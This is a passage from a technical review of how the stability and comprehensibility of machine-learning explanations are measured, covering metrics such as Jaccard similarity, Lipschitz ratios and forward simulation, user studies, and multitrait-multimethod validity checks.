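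When a language model writes the explanation, a stability test can reword either the original question or the request for an explanation. Rewording the question may change the answer or the reasons behind it, like any other small change of input. But once the model has answered, rewording only the request for an explanation can't change how it reached that answer. If one reply then cites a low income and another cites missed payments instead, at least one of them is incomplete or false.

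### Comparing rankings

The simplest stability scores look only at which features come out on top. If A and B are the sets of the k highest-ranked features in two explanations, their Jaccard similarity is:

Jaccard = number of features in both A and B / number in A or B

It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. A rank correlation uses the order as well. For n features without ties, Spearman's version is:

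ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks.

Ahmed, Muhammad and Choi (2026), in *Explainable Intrusion and Anomaly Detection for IoT Sensor Networks*, used Jaccard similarity to measure the stability of SHAP explanations for a system that detects attacks on internet-connected devices. They computed the explanations under five random seeds and compared the top ten features from each run. The mean similarity between runs was 0.87 on one dataset and 0.81 on the other, which means two runs typically shared about nine features. They describe the runs as different "training realizations", so the seed apparently changed the model as well as any sampling in SHAP, and the score doesn't show how much each contributed.

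The significance of the 0.87 depends on how many features SHAP ranked. The final system keeps 15, and two random selections of ten from 15 have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.51. If SHAP instead ranked all 80 original features of the first dataset, the average for random selections would be only about 0.07. It is unclear from the study which applies. The list of important features for the second dataset includes a "Feature 31", so the ranking there may have covered more than 15.

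Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics*, use a score that corrects for chance. For d features, of which each explanation selects k, it is:

stability by subset = 1 − (mean variance of each feature's presence) / ((k/d)(1 − k/d))

A feature's presence is 1 if an explanation selects it and 0 if not. Random selection scores 0 on average, and identical sets score 1. If Ahmed and colleagues' system did rank 15 features, its scores would become roughly 0.8 and 0.7, still far better than chance.

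Velmurugan and colleagues explained each prediction ten times and found SHAP more stable than LIME overall. They also scored the stability of the attribution values. For each feature, they divided the variance of its attributions by the absolute value of their mean, then subtracted the average of these ratios from 1. This score depends on the units of the attributions. Multiplying every attribution by 10 multiplies the variances by 100 but the means by only 10, so the explainer looks less stable even though only the scale has changed.

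Rankings have the opposite weakness, because they can stay unstable even when the values behind them barely change between runs. Suppose an explainer estimates the Shapley values of the running example by sampling orders at random. x1 always gets 2, and whichever of x2 and x3 enters later gets 1. After 1,001 orders, the estimates for x2 and x3 are usually within about 0.03 of the correct 0.5. But x2 still ranks above x3 in half of all runs and below it in the other half. The top-two feature sets from two runs therefore have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.67, the same as if the explainer had sampled only one order.

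One response is to ask how far down a ranking we can trust it. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each explainer 50 times on each input and estimated the distribution of every feature's attribution. They measure how well two features' distributions p and q are separated by:

separation = 1 − (area under the lower of p and q) / (area under the higher of p and q)

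Identical distributions score 0, and distributions that never overlap score 1. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features that all differ from each other by at least a chosen threshold. The sampled Shapley values above would be 2-stable, because x1 is fully separated from whichever feature comes second. This overstates their stability, since x2 and x3 take second place equally often and only first place is reliable. The overstatement arises because the definition doesn't require the last of the top k features to differ from the next feature down.

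When the model was a random forest, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME for every input on two datasets, and for 96 and 74 per cent of inputs on the other two. DiCE, which searches for changes to an input that would change the model's output, was far less stable. On one dataset it tied with a random baseline for 82 per cent of inputs.

### Comparing explanations of neighbouring inputs

For small changes of input, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input. If φ(x) is the attribution for input x, and ‖v‖ is the length of v (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), then the local Lipschitz ratio is:

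L(x) = max over x′ near x of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Lower values mean greater stability. In the running example, suppose x3 moves from 1 to 1.1. The Shapley values go from (2, 0.5, 0.5) to (2, 0.55, 0.55). This change has length 0.071, and dividing it by the input change of 0.1 gives a ratio of about 0.71. One-at-a-time removal goes from (2, 1, 1) to (2, 1.1, 1.1), so its ratio is about 1.41. The constant doesn't change, so its ratio is 0.

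That comparison covers one neighbour, but the formula uses the largest ratio over all neighbours. Among inputs within 0.1 of (1, 1, 1), the largest ratio is 2 for Shapley, from moving x1, and 2.07 for one-at-a-time removal, from moving x2 and x3 together. The explainers are therefore almost equally stable by this measure, though they differed twofold on the single neighbour.

For a real model, finding the worst neighbour takes a search, which may miss it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations for most explainers, but 40 for LIME and SHAP because those run slowly. They also propose a version that takes less computation and compares only real examples from the test data. This version suits categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense.

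Yeh and colleagues leave out the division and fix a radius r instead:

maximum sensitivity = max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

Sensitivity within a radius r can never exceed r times the worst Lipschitz ratio within that radius. For r = 0.1, sensitivity is 0.2 for Shapley, 0.207 for one-at-a-time removal and 0 for the constant explanation. Yeh and colleagues note that a constant explanation always has the best possible score, so they don't recommend minimising sensitivity on its own.

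Noise can look like sensitivity to the input under both measures. If we estimate Shapley values from 100 random orders, two runs on the same input typically differ by about 0.1. For two inputs 0.01 apart, noise alone then produces a ratio of around 10, while the true ratio for a move in x3 is 0.71. This may partly explain why Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found explainers that probe the model with altered inputs, such as LIME, less stable than those that use gradients (the slopes of the output with respect to each feature). Fixing the random seed or averaging many runs would help separate noise from sensitivity.

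### Allowing for the model's behaviour

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that these measures implicitly assume that the model behaves the same way on similar inputs. A neural network can give two neighbouring inputs the same label by different internal routes, and then, they argue, the explanation should change. They propose three ratios, all with the percentage change in each attribution on top:

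relative input stability = max ‖% change in φ‖ / ‖% change in x‖

relative representation stability = max ‖% change in φ‖ / ‖% change in internal representation‖

relative output stability = max ‖% change in φ‖ / ‖change in output‖

The maximum is over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and a small minimum value in the denominator prevents division by zero. Despite their names, all three measure instability, so lower is better. For the move of x3 to 1.1, with the two terms 2·x1 and x2·x3 as the internal representation, the scores are:

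| Measure | Shapley | One-at-a-time | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz ratio | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Relative input stability | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Relative representation stability | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Relative output stability | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

The two explainers other than the constant now tie, because their Lipschitz ratios differed only in that one-at-a-time removal gives x2 and x3 larger numbers. The constant still gets a perfect score. These ratios allow for changes in an explanation when the model's behaviour changes, but they don't penalise an explanation that should have changed and didn't.

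Relative output stability can also penalise a correct explanation. If the input moves from (1, 1, 1) to (0.9, 1.2, 1), the output stays at 3, because x1 contributes 0.2 less and the product 0.2 more. The Shapley values rightly change to (1.8, 0.6, 0.6). Since the output hasn't changed, the formula divides by the small minimum set for its denominator, and the resulting score indicates extreme instability. Relative representation stability avoids this error and gives about 1.34, but requires access to the model's internals.

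Agarwal and colleagues tested six explainers and a random control on three datasets. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable by the representation and output measures, with an average lead of 12.7 per cent. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) helps explain this result by proving that SmoothGrad's Lipschitz ratio can't exceed the model's largest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the amount of noise. A steeper model therefore allows less stable explanations. Adding noise lowers the limit for any model, and with enough noise SmoothGrad would approach the constant explainer.

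### Do the measures detect instability?

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, tested maximum sensitivity and average sensitivity, which averages over neighbours instead of taking the worst case. They first trained a decision tree on synthetic images and read each explanation off the tree. Both measures gave these explanations a sensitivity of 0.000, as expected. They then replaced both the explanations and the outputs with random noise. They expected a score of 1, but maximum sensitivity was 0.011 and average sensitivity was 0.010, so pure noise scored as almost perfectly stable.

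The first test is weak evidence that the measures work. An explanation taken directly from a decision tree should change when an input crosses one of the tree's thresholds, so perfect explanations don't always have a sensitivity of 0. A broken measure that always returned 0 would also pass this test but fail the other, and the actual results were close to that pattern.

The failure on random noise is more serious, but its cause is unclear. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute it to the measures counting only neighbours whose predictions are similar, but their published formulas restrict the distance between inputs, not between predictions. Under those formulas, two independent noise maps of 100 pixels would typically differ by about 14, and the score isn't capped at 1. The software may have rescaled the maps or reused the same noise. The result is a good reason to test any stability software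 on random explanations before relying on it, but it doesn't show that the definition of maximum sensitivity is wrong.

### Is stability a prerequisite for fidelity?

Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, say that it is. They define stability as giving similar explanations for similar inputs, and faithfulness as accuracy about the model's internal state. Their only argument is that an explanation that isn't "adequately stable" is unlikely to be faithful. They also think stability may be the only one of their criteria that researchers can measure effectively without human participants, so it would be convenient if it could screen out unfaithful explanations. The argument seems to need these steps:

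1. A faithful explanation accurately reflects the model's internal state.
2. Similar inputs produce similar internal states.
3. Accurate reflections of similar states are themselves similar.
4. So if the explanations of two similar inputs differ greatly, at least one is unfaithful.

The conclusion follows from the premise that similar inputs produce similar internal states, but that premise is false for some models. One such model outputs x1 when x3 is at least 1, and x2 otherwise. A lender would have this kind of model if it scored older applicants on income and younger ones on savings. The output is 1 at both (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0.99), but it comes from x1 at the first point and x2 at the second. One-at-a-time removal correctly changes from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), so its Lipschitz ratio is 141. Shapley changes from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0, 1, 0), so its ratio is 71. The constant explanation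 is perfectly stable but does not show the switch from x1 to x2.

We could keep the premise by counting inputs as similar only if they produce similar internal states. But we would then have to examine those states before testing stability, so the test would no longer be a convenient screen.

Similar states can also have dissimilar explanations if each explanation names only the most important feature. For the model x1 + x2, that feature is x1 at (1.01, 1) and x2 at (1, 1.01). Both explanations are accurate, but their Jaccard similarity is 0.

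Pinto and Paquette's claim is more plausible as a rule of thumb than as a strict requirement. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, show that models whose outputs vary smoothly around an input tend to have stable explanations. So if we know that a model is smooth, we have reason to doubt an erratic explanation of it.

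In real image classifiers, the slope of the output often changes sharply between similar images. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that it looked almost identical, and the classifier's probability for the breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307. The saliency map, which shows how steeply the output responds to each pixel, changed dramatically. Software can compute these slopes exactly, so both maps may well be accurate at their own points, but the change shows that neither describes the surrounding neighbourhood.

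*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy, also places the conflict between fidelity at a point and fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood, rather than between fidelity and stability as such. Yeh and colleagues report that moderate smoothing can reduce both sensitivity and infidelity. Which kind of fidelity we need depends on the purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that an engineer tracing a fault may want to see every influence on one output, including unstable ones. Someone using the model to learn about the world may want an explanation that is more stable than the model itself.

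The claim is strongest for a random explainer that runs twice on the same input. The model's internal state is then identical, so the doubtful premise is trivially true. If there is one correct attribution φ, and two runs return e1 and e2, then:

‖e1 − e2‖ ≤ ‖e1 − φ‖ + ‖e2 − φ‖

At least one of the two runs must therefore be wrong by at least half the distance between their results. If we estimate Shapley values from a single random order, we get either (2, 1, 0) or (2, 0, 1). These are 1.41 apart, and each is 0.71 from the correct values, (2, 0.5, 0.5). Their average is correct, so we can reduce the error by sampling more orders, without abandoning the explainer.

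In a related result, Conti and colleagues prove that if a random explainer's attributions converge on the true ones as its noise vanishes, neighbouring features in the ranking reach the maximum separation of 1. The proof assumes that no two true attributions are equal, and it would also work if the explainer converged on distinct false values. An explainer that always returned (3, 2, 1) would get the maximum score, while one that correctly gave x2 and x3 the same distribution around 0.5 would get 0 for that pair.

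The inequality above requires a single correct explanation, even when the explainer is random. For a rejected loan applicant, DiCE may suggest a higher income in one run and a smaller loan in another. If either change would reverse the decision, both explanations are true, and the lender can check each by running the model on the changed application.

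## How is comprehensibility defined and measured?

An explanation can be comprehensible without being true. Almost anyone can follow the constant explainer's claim that every feature contributes 1.

Researchers measure comprehensibility in four main ways:

| Measure | What researchers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computed proxy | Calculate a property of the explanation, such as its length | Whether anybody understands it |
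| Self-rating | Ask people how well they understood | Mistakes that people haven't noticed |
| Content questions | Ask people about the information in the explanation | What people wrongly read into it, unless the questions cover that too |
| Forward simulation | Ask people to predict the model's output | Whether a wrong prediction is the fault of the reader or the explanation |

Forward simulation has a close variant, counterfactual prediction, in which people predict how the output would change if the input did.

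### Proxies that a computer can calculate

The simplest proxies for comprehensibility count the features or rules in an explanation. Researchers call an attribution sparse if most of its values are zero, and usually assume that sparse attributions are easier to understand. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Narayanan and colleagues in which 100 people responded more slowly and were less satisfied when explanations were longer, repeated more variables or contained more separate ideas. But people can respond slowly to an explanation, or be dissatisfied with it, and still understand it. Counting also can't distinguish the three explanations in the running example, because each has three non-zero numbers.

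Another proxy uses familiarity instead of length. Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, present an explainer for image classifiers called ClaDec. It trains a second network, a decoder, to redraw the input image from the activity in one layer of the classifier. Details that the classifier has discarded by that layer come out blurred or altered. Schneider and Vlachos assume that people more easily understand what they are familiar with, and that they are familiar with images like those in the training data. They therefore measure comprehensibility by the distance between the original image X and the redrawn image X̂:

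reconstruction loss = ‖X − X̂‖

A lower loss counts as greater comprehensibility. The decoder can also learn to produce images that the classifier labels correctly, and a setting α between 0 and 1 controls how much weight this second aim gets. As a proxy for fidelity, Schneider and Vlachos train a new classifier on the redrawn images and measure its accuracy. For one type of network, the results were:

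| α | Reconstruction loss | Accuracy of the new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.49 | 88.2% |
| 0.9 | 8.35 | 90.1% |
| 0.999 | 25.4 | 90.3% |
| 1 | 285.5 | 90.3% |

They present this as a trade-off between comprehensibility and fidelity, but almost all of the gain in accuracy came with only an 11 per cent rise in the loss. Moving α all the way to 1 made the images unrecognisable and did not improve the accuracy further.

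The weakness of the proxy is that someone can recognise a picture without learning anything about the classifier. An unaltered copy of the input would score perfectly but, as Schneider and Vlachos acknowledge, would reveal nothing about the model. Another of their experiments, in which they redrew images from a network at several stages of its training, points to the same problem. By this proxy, the explanations were more comprehensible before training, when the loss was 5.4 and the network's accuracy was 10 per cent, than at the end, when the loss was 6.1 and the accuracy was 90 per cent.

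### Testing readers on the content

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, gave an early definition of comprehensibility that researchers could apply by running a test. Their model was the reading test that schoolchildren take, in which pupils study a passage and answer questions about it. In place of the passage they used a program P, a set of logical rules that a computer had learned or could learn. For a population of people S, they define:

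C(S, P) = mean accuracy with which people from S, after studying P briefly and without seeing it again, use P to classify new cases

They wanted to test a standard that the AI researcher Donald Michie set in 1988. Michie called a learning system "ultra-strong" if it could teach people what it had learned, so that they performed better than they would after studying the data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still recommends this as a central objective for AI systems that do science.

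In the first experiment, 78 cognitive science students read rules for four family relations and answered seven questions about each. The rules referred to the relation only as "p", so the students had to work out its meaning. Those who correctly named "grandparent" averaged 6.6 out of 7 on its questions, compared with 5.0 for those who named it wrongly. The task was easier than the definition requires, because the students saw the rules again when the questions began.

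The results also illustrate that a program with fewer symbols can be harder to understand. Muggleton and colleagues define a program's textual complexity as the total number of occurrences of predicates (the names of relations), functions and variables in it. By my count, the full version of "great-grandparent" scores 96 and "ancestor" scores 30. But students averaged about 4.2 out of 7 on "ancestor", which is recursive (its definition refers to itself), and 6.2 on "great-grandparent". The comparison is rough, because some students saw a shortened "great-grandparent" and everyone did "ancestor" last, when they may have been tired.

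The second experiment presented the grandparent rule as a problem in fictional chemistry. Participants couldn't work out the rule from examples, but they could apply it after reading the version a computer had learned, which met Michie's standard. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) later turned this comparison into a general measure. It compares people's accuracy with and without a machine's explanation, so it can also detect explanations that reduce accuracy.

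Muggleton and colleagues' rules were both the explanation and the model, so they could attribute errors to their readers. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues also made sure that all of their explanations were faithful, by explaining two kinds of model simple enough to inspect, logistic regression and decision trees. They asked 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, about predictions that someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease.

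Each participant saw four explanations: a chart of each feature's overall importance, a plot of how the prediction varied with two features (a decision surface), a counterfactual (a small change to the person's data that would have changed the prediction), and the model itself. For each explanation, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One statement concerned information that the explanation contained, and the other concerned information that it lacked, so the correct answer to the second was always "cannot infer". For example, one statement paired with the importance chart claimed that a higher body mass index raised the predicted risk, but the chart didn't show the direction of the effect.

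When asked about information the explanations contained, 85 per cent of participants were right about the decision surface, 68 per cent about feature importance, 53 per cent about the counterfactual and 50 per cent about the model itself. They did worse on information the explanations left out. The best result was for the counterfactual, where only 39 per cent recognised that they couldn't infer the answer. Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people find easiest to understand are also the most likely to mislead them.

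The study clearly shows that people can understand an explanation's content and still read too much into it. It gives weaker evidence that easier explanations are more misleading. In the study's regression, only the counterfactual differed significantly from the model itself on missing information. Feature importance and the decision surface did not, even though participants understood their content much better. Participants who scored well on the information in the explanations also did about as well as everyone else on the missing information.

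The counterfactual's result may also arise because people confused by the explanation answered "cannot infer" to both statements, which would be wrong for the first and right for the second. This would make a confusing explanation look less misleading. Xuan and colleagues found that less confident participants chose "cannot infer" only slightly more often than average, but this doesn't show whether some explanations led people to choose it more often than others.

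### Forward simulation and its dependence on fidelity

Many researchers care more about whether an explanation helps people understand the model than about whether people understand the explanation itself. Forward simulation directly tests understanding of the model, but the result depends on the explanation's fidelity as well as its comprehensibility.

Suppose two people each get an attribution for the running example, 2·x1 + x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1). One gets the Shapley values (2, 0.5, 0.5) and the other gets the one-at-a-time values (2, 1, 1). Both are told to predict the effect of removing features by adding up their attributions, and both do so without error:

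| Removed | Actual drop in output | Prediction from Shapley values | Prediction from one-at-a-time values |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 and x3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Only the reader of the Shapley values answers correctly when the question is about removing both features, and only the other reader does when it is about removing x2 alone. Yet both understood their explanations equally well. The table repeats part of the earlier infidelity calculation, except that people do the addition.

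We can separate the two sources of error by writing down what a reader should predict if they apply the explanation correctly. Call this the implied change. Then:

predicted − actual = (predicted − implied) + (implied − actual)

The first bracket is the reader's error and the second is the explanation's error. For the reader who added the one-at-a-time values of x2 and x3, the reader's error is 0 and the explanation's error is 1. The errors can also cancel. A reader who misunderstood the instructions and counted only the larger of the two values would correctly predict a drop of 1, and would therefore score better on forward simulation than the first reader despite understanding less.

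A study could report both brackets by comparing people's predictions with both the implied change and the model. This requires an agreed way to read the explanation. A careful reader might object that one-at-a-time values aren't meant to be added, so the right answer for x2 and x3 together is "cannot infer". If so, the explanation doesn't contain the information needed to answer the forward-simulation question.

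### Predicting an image classifier

Yang, Vong and colleagues ran a forward-simulation experiment with 631 participants (*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, 2021). Each participant saw 150 pictures and, without feedback, chose which of two categories an image classifier would assign to each picture. The 15 conditions varied in whether participants saw the categories' names, example images from each category, or saliency maps marking the pixels that most affected the classifier's output.

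Bayesian teaching is a way of choosing the examples. It simulates a learner and favours examples that lead this learner to the classifier's answer:

probability of choosing a set of examples ∝ probability that the simulated learner, given those examples, picks the classifier's category

Yang and colleagues call the participants' prediction accuracy "fidelity". This is another jingle error by the standards of the first section, because the score compares a person with the model and doesn't assess the explanation separately. It even exists for people who saw no explanation. The main comparison was between 76 such people and 66 who saw category names, helpful examples and saliency maps:

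| Correct predictions | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Pictures the classifier got right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Pictures the classifier got wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the classifier would give the same answer they would, which Yang and colleagues call belief projection. Explanations made people better at predicting the classifier's mistakes but worse at predicting its correct answers. The explanations seem to have helped people judge when to doubt the classifier, rather than just making them doubt it more often. If the group without explanations had reversed 9 per cent of their answers at random, their accuracy on the classifier's correct answers would have fallen to 78.9 per cent, the same as with explanations, but their accuracy on its mistakes would have risen only to about 36 per cent.

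The overall improvement still depends heavily on the choice of pictures. Yang and colleagues used 100 that the classifier got wrong and 50 that it got right. If we keep the accuracies in the table but change this mix, the explanations stop helping once the classifier is right about 64 per cent of the time. For a classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time, people's accuracy in predicting its answers would fall from 80 per cent without explanations to 75 per cent with them. People might behave differently with another set of pictures, but the calculation shows why a single forward-simulation score can be misleading. We also can't tell from the experiment how many of the remaining errors came from people misreading the saliency maps and how many from maps that misrepresented the classifier.

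*Conversational Explanations* (2025) tests understanding by showing participants three classifiers that make the same decisions on five images and asking them to choose the one that is most accurate on other images. Only the explanations differ, so participants have to base their choice on those. But the researchers deliberately selected images for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable-looking explanations. Participants could therefore do well by picking the most reasonable-looking explanation, so the test partly measures plausibility.

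### Why people can feel they understand when they don't

Self-ratings are easy to collect, usually by asking people how far they agree with a statement such as "this explanation is easy to understand". They can match actual understanding. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, participants rated feature importance and the decision surface as the easiest to understand, and these were also the explanations whose content they understood best. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), which used loan decisions, people also reported understanding counterfactuals less well than feature-based explanations.

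The ratings are less informative about mistakes people don't notice. Suppose someone reads the Shapley value of 0.5 for x2 and concludes that removing x2 would lower the output by 0.5. The correct figure is 1, but nothing in the explanation would confuse them, so they would probably rate it as easy to understand. Xuan and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence for feature importance and for the model itself. Participants who wrongly drew a conclusion from missing information were more confident than those who realised they couldn't draw one.

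Psychologists call a more general version of this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts Rozenblit and Keil's finding that people are confident that they know how things like bicycles and zips work until someone asks them for a detailed explanation. The paper also describes how Chromik and colleagues found the same pattern with AI. After seeing explanations of a model, people felt that they understood its behaviour, but they were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

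Participants in Chromik and colleagues' study may have understood the explanations well but overestimated how much they had learned about the model. The explanations were local, so each described one decision, and even a perfect understanding of one decision may not be enough to predict another. A study needs content questions as well as forward simulation to distinguish misunderstanding an explanation from overestimating what it reveals about the model.

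Because of the illusion, it also matters when people rate their own understanding. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of group recommender systems, asked people to rate their understanding before and after a six-question test, and used only the later rating in its analysis. If taking a test makes people realise how little they know, the later rating should be more accurate. But it also reflects the effect of the test, which most people who use an explanation in practice won't have taken.

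*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compares useful explanations with "placebic" ones, which mostly restated instructions that participants already knew. It concludes that researchers shouldn't rely on subjective measures without objective ones. Its participants had no expertise in machine learning or in the task, and the paper cites evidence that ratings from task experts are more informative. The conclusion seems right for the general public, but a doctor's rating of a medical explanation may be stronger evidence.

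Other recent work tries to prevent these misunderstandings. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes pairing explanations so that one supplies information people might wrongly infer from the other. In the running example, showing the one-at-a-time values as well would correct someone who had misread the Shapley value of x2. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) uses conversation to correct readers, and cautions against blaming readers alone for misunderstandings, since omissions in the explanation also contribute.

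### Whose understanding?

Muggleton and colleagues define comprehensibility for a population S as well as a program P, and their own data show why the population matters. In a pilot of the family-relation questions, 13 of 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, who had a strong background in logic and programming, answered every question correctly. The 78 cognitive science students in the main experiment, who had taken at least one course in the same programming language, averaged about 22 out of 28. The pilot was on paper and the main experiment was online, but the difference in training is the more obvious explanation for the gap in scores.

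A computed proxy gives one score for all audiences. Using ClaDec's reconstruction loss, for instance, assumes that everyone is equally familiar with the training images. This may be reasonable for images of handbags and shoes, but a radiologist and a patient would understand very different things from the same reconstructed X-ray.

Knowledge of the subject can also determine which kind of explanation helps. Yang and colleagues had a separate group rate how familiar each pair of categories was. When the classifier was right, example images mainly helped people predict its answers for unfamiliar categories, such as two similar breeds of terrier. Saliency maps were more useful for spotting mistakes in familiar categories, perhaps because people have to know what a barn looks like to notice that the map highlights the wrong part of it. The result of a study comparing examples with saliency maps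 could therefore depend on how well its participants knew the categories.

Scores on the eight comprehension questions also rose with general education in the study by Xuan and colleagues, by about a third of a point for each higher level. But people who were better at reading graphs did slightly worse on questions about the information in the explanations (a correlation of −0.20), even though two of the four explanations were usually graphical. It is not clear why the correlation was negative.

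In *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), Mangold, Zietz and colleagues reviewed 65 user studies and sorted their audiences into AI novices, who use AI products in daily life, and data experts, who use machine learning for analysis, research or decisions. They found no studies aimed at AI experts, who build the models and explainers, but noted that popular explainers such as LIME are still better suited to AI developers than to the public. These studies therefore provide little evidence of how well such explainers serve the people most likely to use them.

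## What would show that two measures capture different things?

Suppose a study reports a correlation of 0.3 between its fidelity and comprehensibility scores. The scores may well capture different qualities, but the correlation could also be low because one score is mostly noise or because the "fidelity" score doesn't measure fidelity. To rule out these other causes, we need to know how reliable each score is and whether it agrees with other measures of the same quality.

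### Reliability and the two kinds of validity

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the social-science theory of measurement to machine learning. They start with a person's height, where every reading contains some error:

reading = true height + error

If the errors are random and average to zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. A score's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences rather than random error. It ranges from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no noise. One way to estimate it is to measure the same things twice and correlate the results.

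*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), on using language models as judges, distinguishes random error from systematic error, which repeating the measurement does not remove. Jacobs and Wallach cite a finding that both men and women exaggerate their height on dating websites, men more than women. A man who always claims to be 185 centimetres tall gives a reliable answer, even if it is false.

Convergent validity is evidence that different measures of the same construct agree. Discriminant validity concerns measures of different constructs. In *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, Rönkkö and Cho (2022) say two measures have it if their correlation, after correction for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring distinct constructs. They treat it as a feature of the measures, not of the constructs, so if a questionnaire can't separate fidelity from comprehensibility,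 its questions may be at fault.

Discriminant validity means little without reliability and convergent validity. Two scores that measure the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.5, will correlate at only 0.5, so noise alone can make one quality look like two. A "fidelity" score that just counts the words in an explanation can be reliable and almost unrelated to stability, so it would pass a test of discriminant validity. We would discover the mistake only by comparing the score with another measure of fidelity.

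That comparison is fair only if both measures are meant to capture the same thing. Shanklin and colleagues say that checking for convergence suits procedures that estimate one agreed quantity, such as two ways of approximating the same set of altered inputs. Infidelity over single removals and infidelity over all seven removals are different quantities, so the check doesn't suit them. Jacobs and Wallach go further about fairness, and think that rival measures often express rival values. A weak correlation between two "fidelity" scores therefore shows that we can't use one in place of the other, but not that either is a bad measure.

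### Three qualities, three methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed checking both kinds of validity at once. Researchers measure each of several qualities, or "traits", by several methods, then correlate all the scores with one another. They need several methods because scores can correlate just because they come from the same method. For example, people who tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire will give high ratings for every quality.

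For explanations, the measures might be:

| Quality | Computation | Behavioural test | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Infidelity, reversed | Whether people find a planted flaw in the model with the explanation's help | Perceived fidelity |
| Stability | Maximum sensitivity, reversed | Whether people make the same predictions from explanations of two similar inputs | How similar people find the two explanations |
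| Comprehensibility | Sparsity | Content questions | Self-rated understanding |

All nine scores need the same unit of analysis, such as the explanation.

The full table of correlations has nine rows and nine columns. The smaller version below leaves out the behavioural tests and uses invented numbers. F, S and C stand for fidelity, stability and comprehensibility. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains that the diagonal shows each measure's reliability rather than its correlation with itself, which would always be 1.

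| | Computed F | Computed S | Computed C | Rated F | Rated S | Rated C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed F | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Computed S | 0.20 | (0.90) | | | | |
| Computed C | 0.10 | 0.15 | (0.95) | | | |
| Rated F | **0.55** | 0.15 | 0.05 | (0.80) | | |
| Rated S | 0.15 | **0.50** | 0.10 | 0.45 | (0.80) | |
| Rated C | 0.05 | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0.35 | 0.40 | (0.85) |

The bold figures are correlations between two measures of the same quality. They are substantial, which is evidence of convergent validity, and much higher than the correlations between different qualities measured by different methods, which are at most 0.15.

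A harder requirement is that the bold figures exceed the correlations between different qualities measured by the same method. They do here, but not by much, since the ratings correlate with each other at up to 0.45. If those correlations rose to 0.80, an explanation's stability rating would predict its fidelity rating better than its computed fidelity score does. We would then suspect a halo effect, in which a general impression of an explanation raises or lowers all its ratings together.

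Campbell and Fiske also wanted the relations between qualities to look similar under every method. In this table, the most closely related pair is fidelity and stability, and the least closely related is fidelity and comprehensibility, whether we use computed scores or ratings.

Some of the nine measures may not make sense in practice. A behavioural test can't isolate fidelity because, as in forward simulation, an error may come from either the reader or the explanation. In the behavioural test of stability, a reader who ignores the explanations may well make the same predictions both times and so score as stable, just as a constant explainer does. People can rate stability only if they see at least two explanations. Sparsity doesn't involve a reader.

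If we drop the two doubtful behavioural tests and sparsity, rating is the only method that covers all three qualities. To compare comprehensibility with fidelity by the same method, we would then have to ask people to rate both, which is where a halo effect is most likely. We also couldn't check whether the three qualities are related in the same way under another method.

Tables of this kind are rare even where they are easier to fill in. In three organisational research journals, Rönkkö and Cho found 105 articles that assessed discriminant validity, and only one used this approach. Most studies in organisational research give people one questionnaire once and rely on the statistics below.

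### Correcting for unreliability

The original criteria compare raw correlations, which noise makes too low. Marsh et al. have recently extended the approach to use latent correlations, meaning estimates of how the constructs themselves correlate. The oldest way to estimate one is to divide by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

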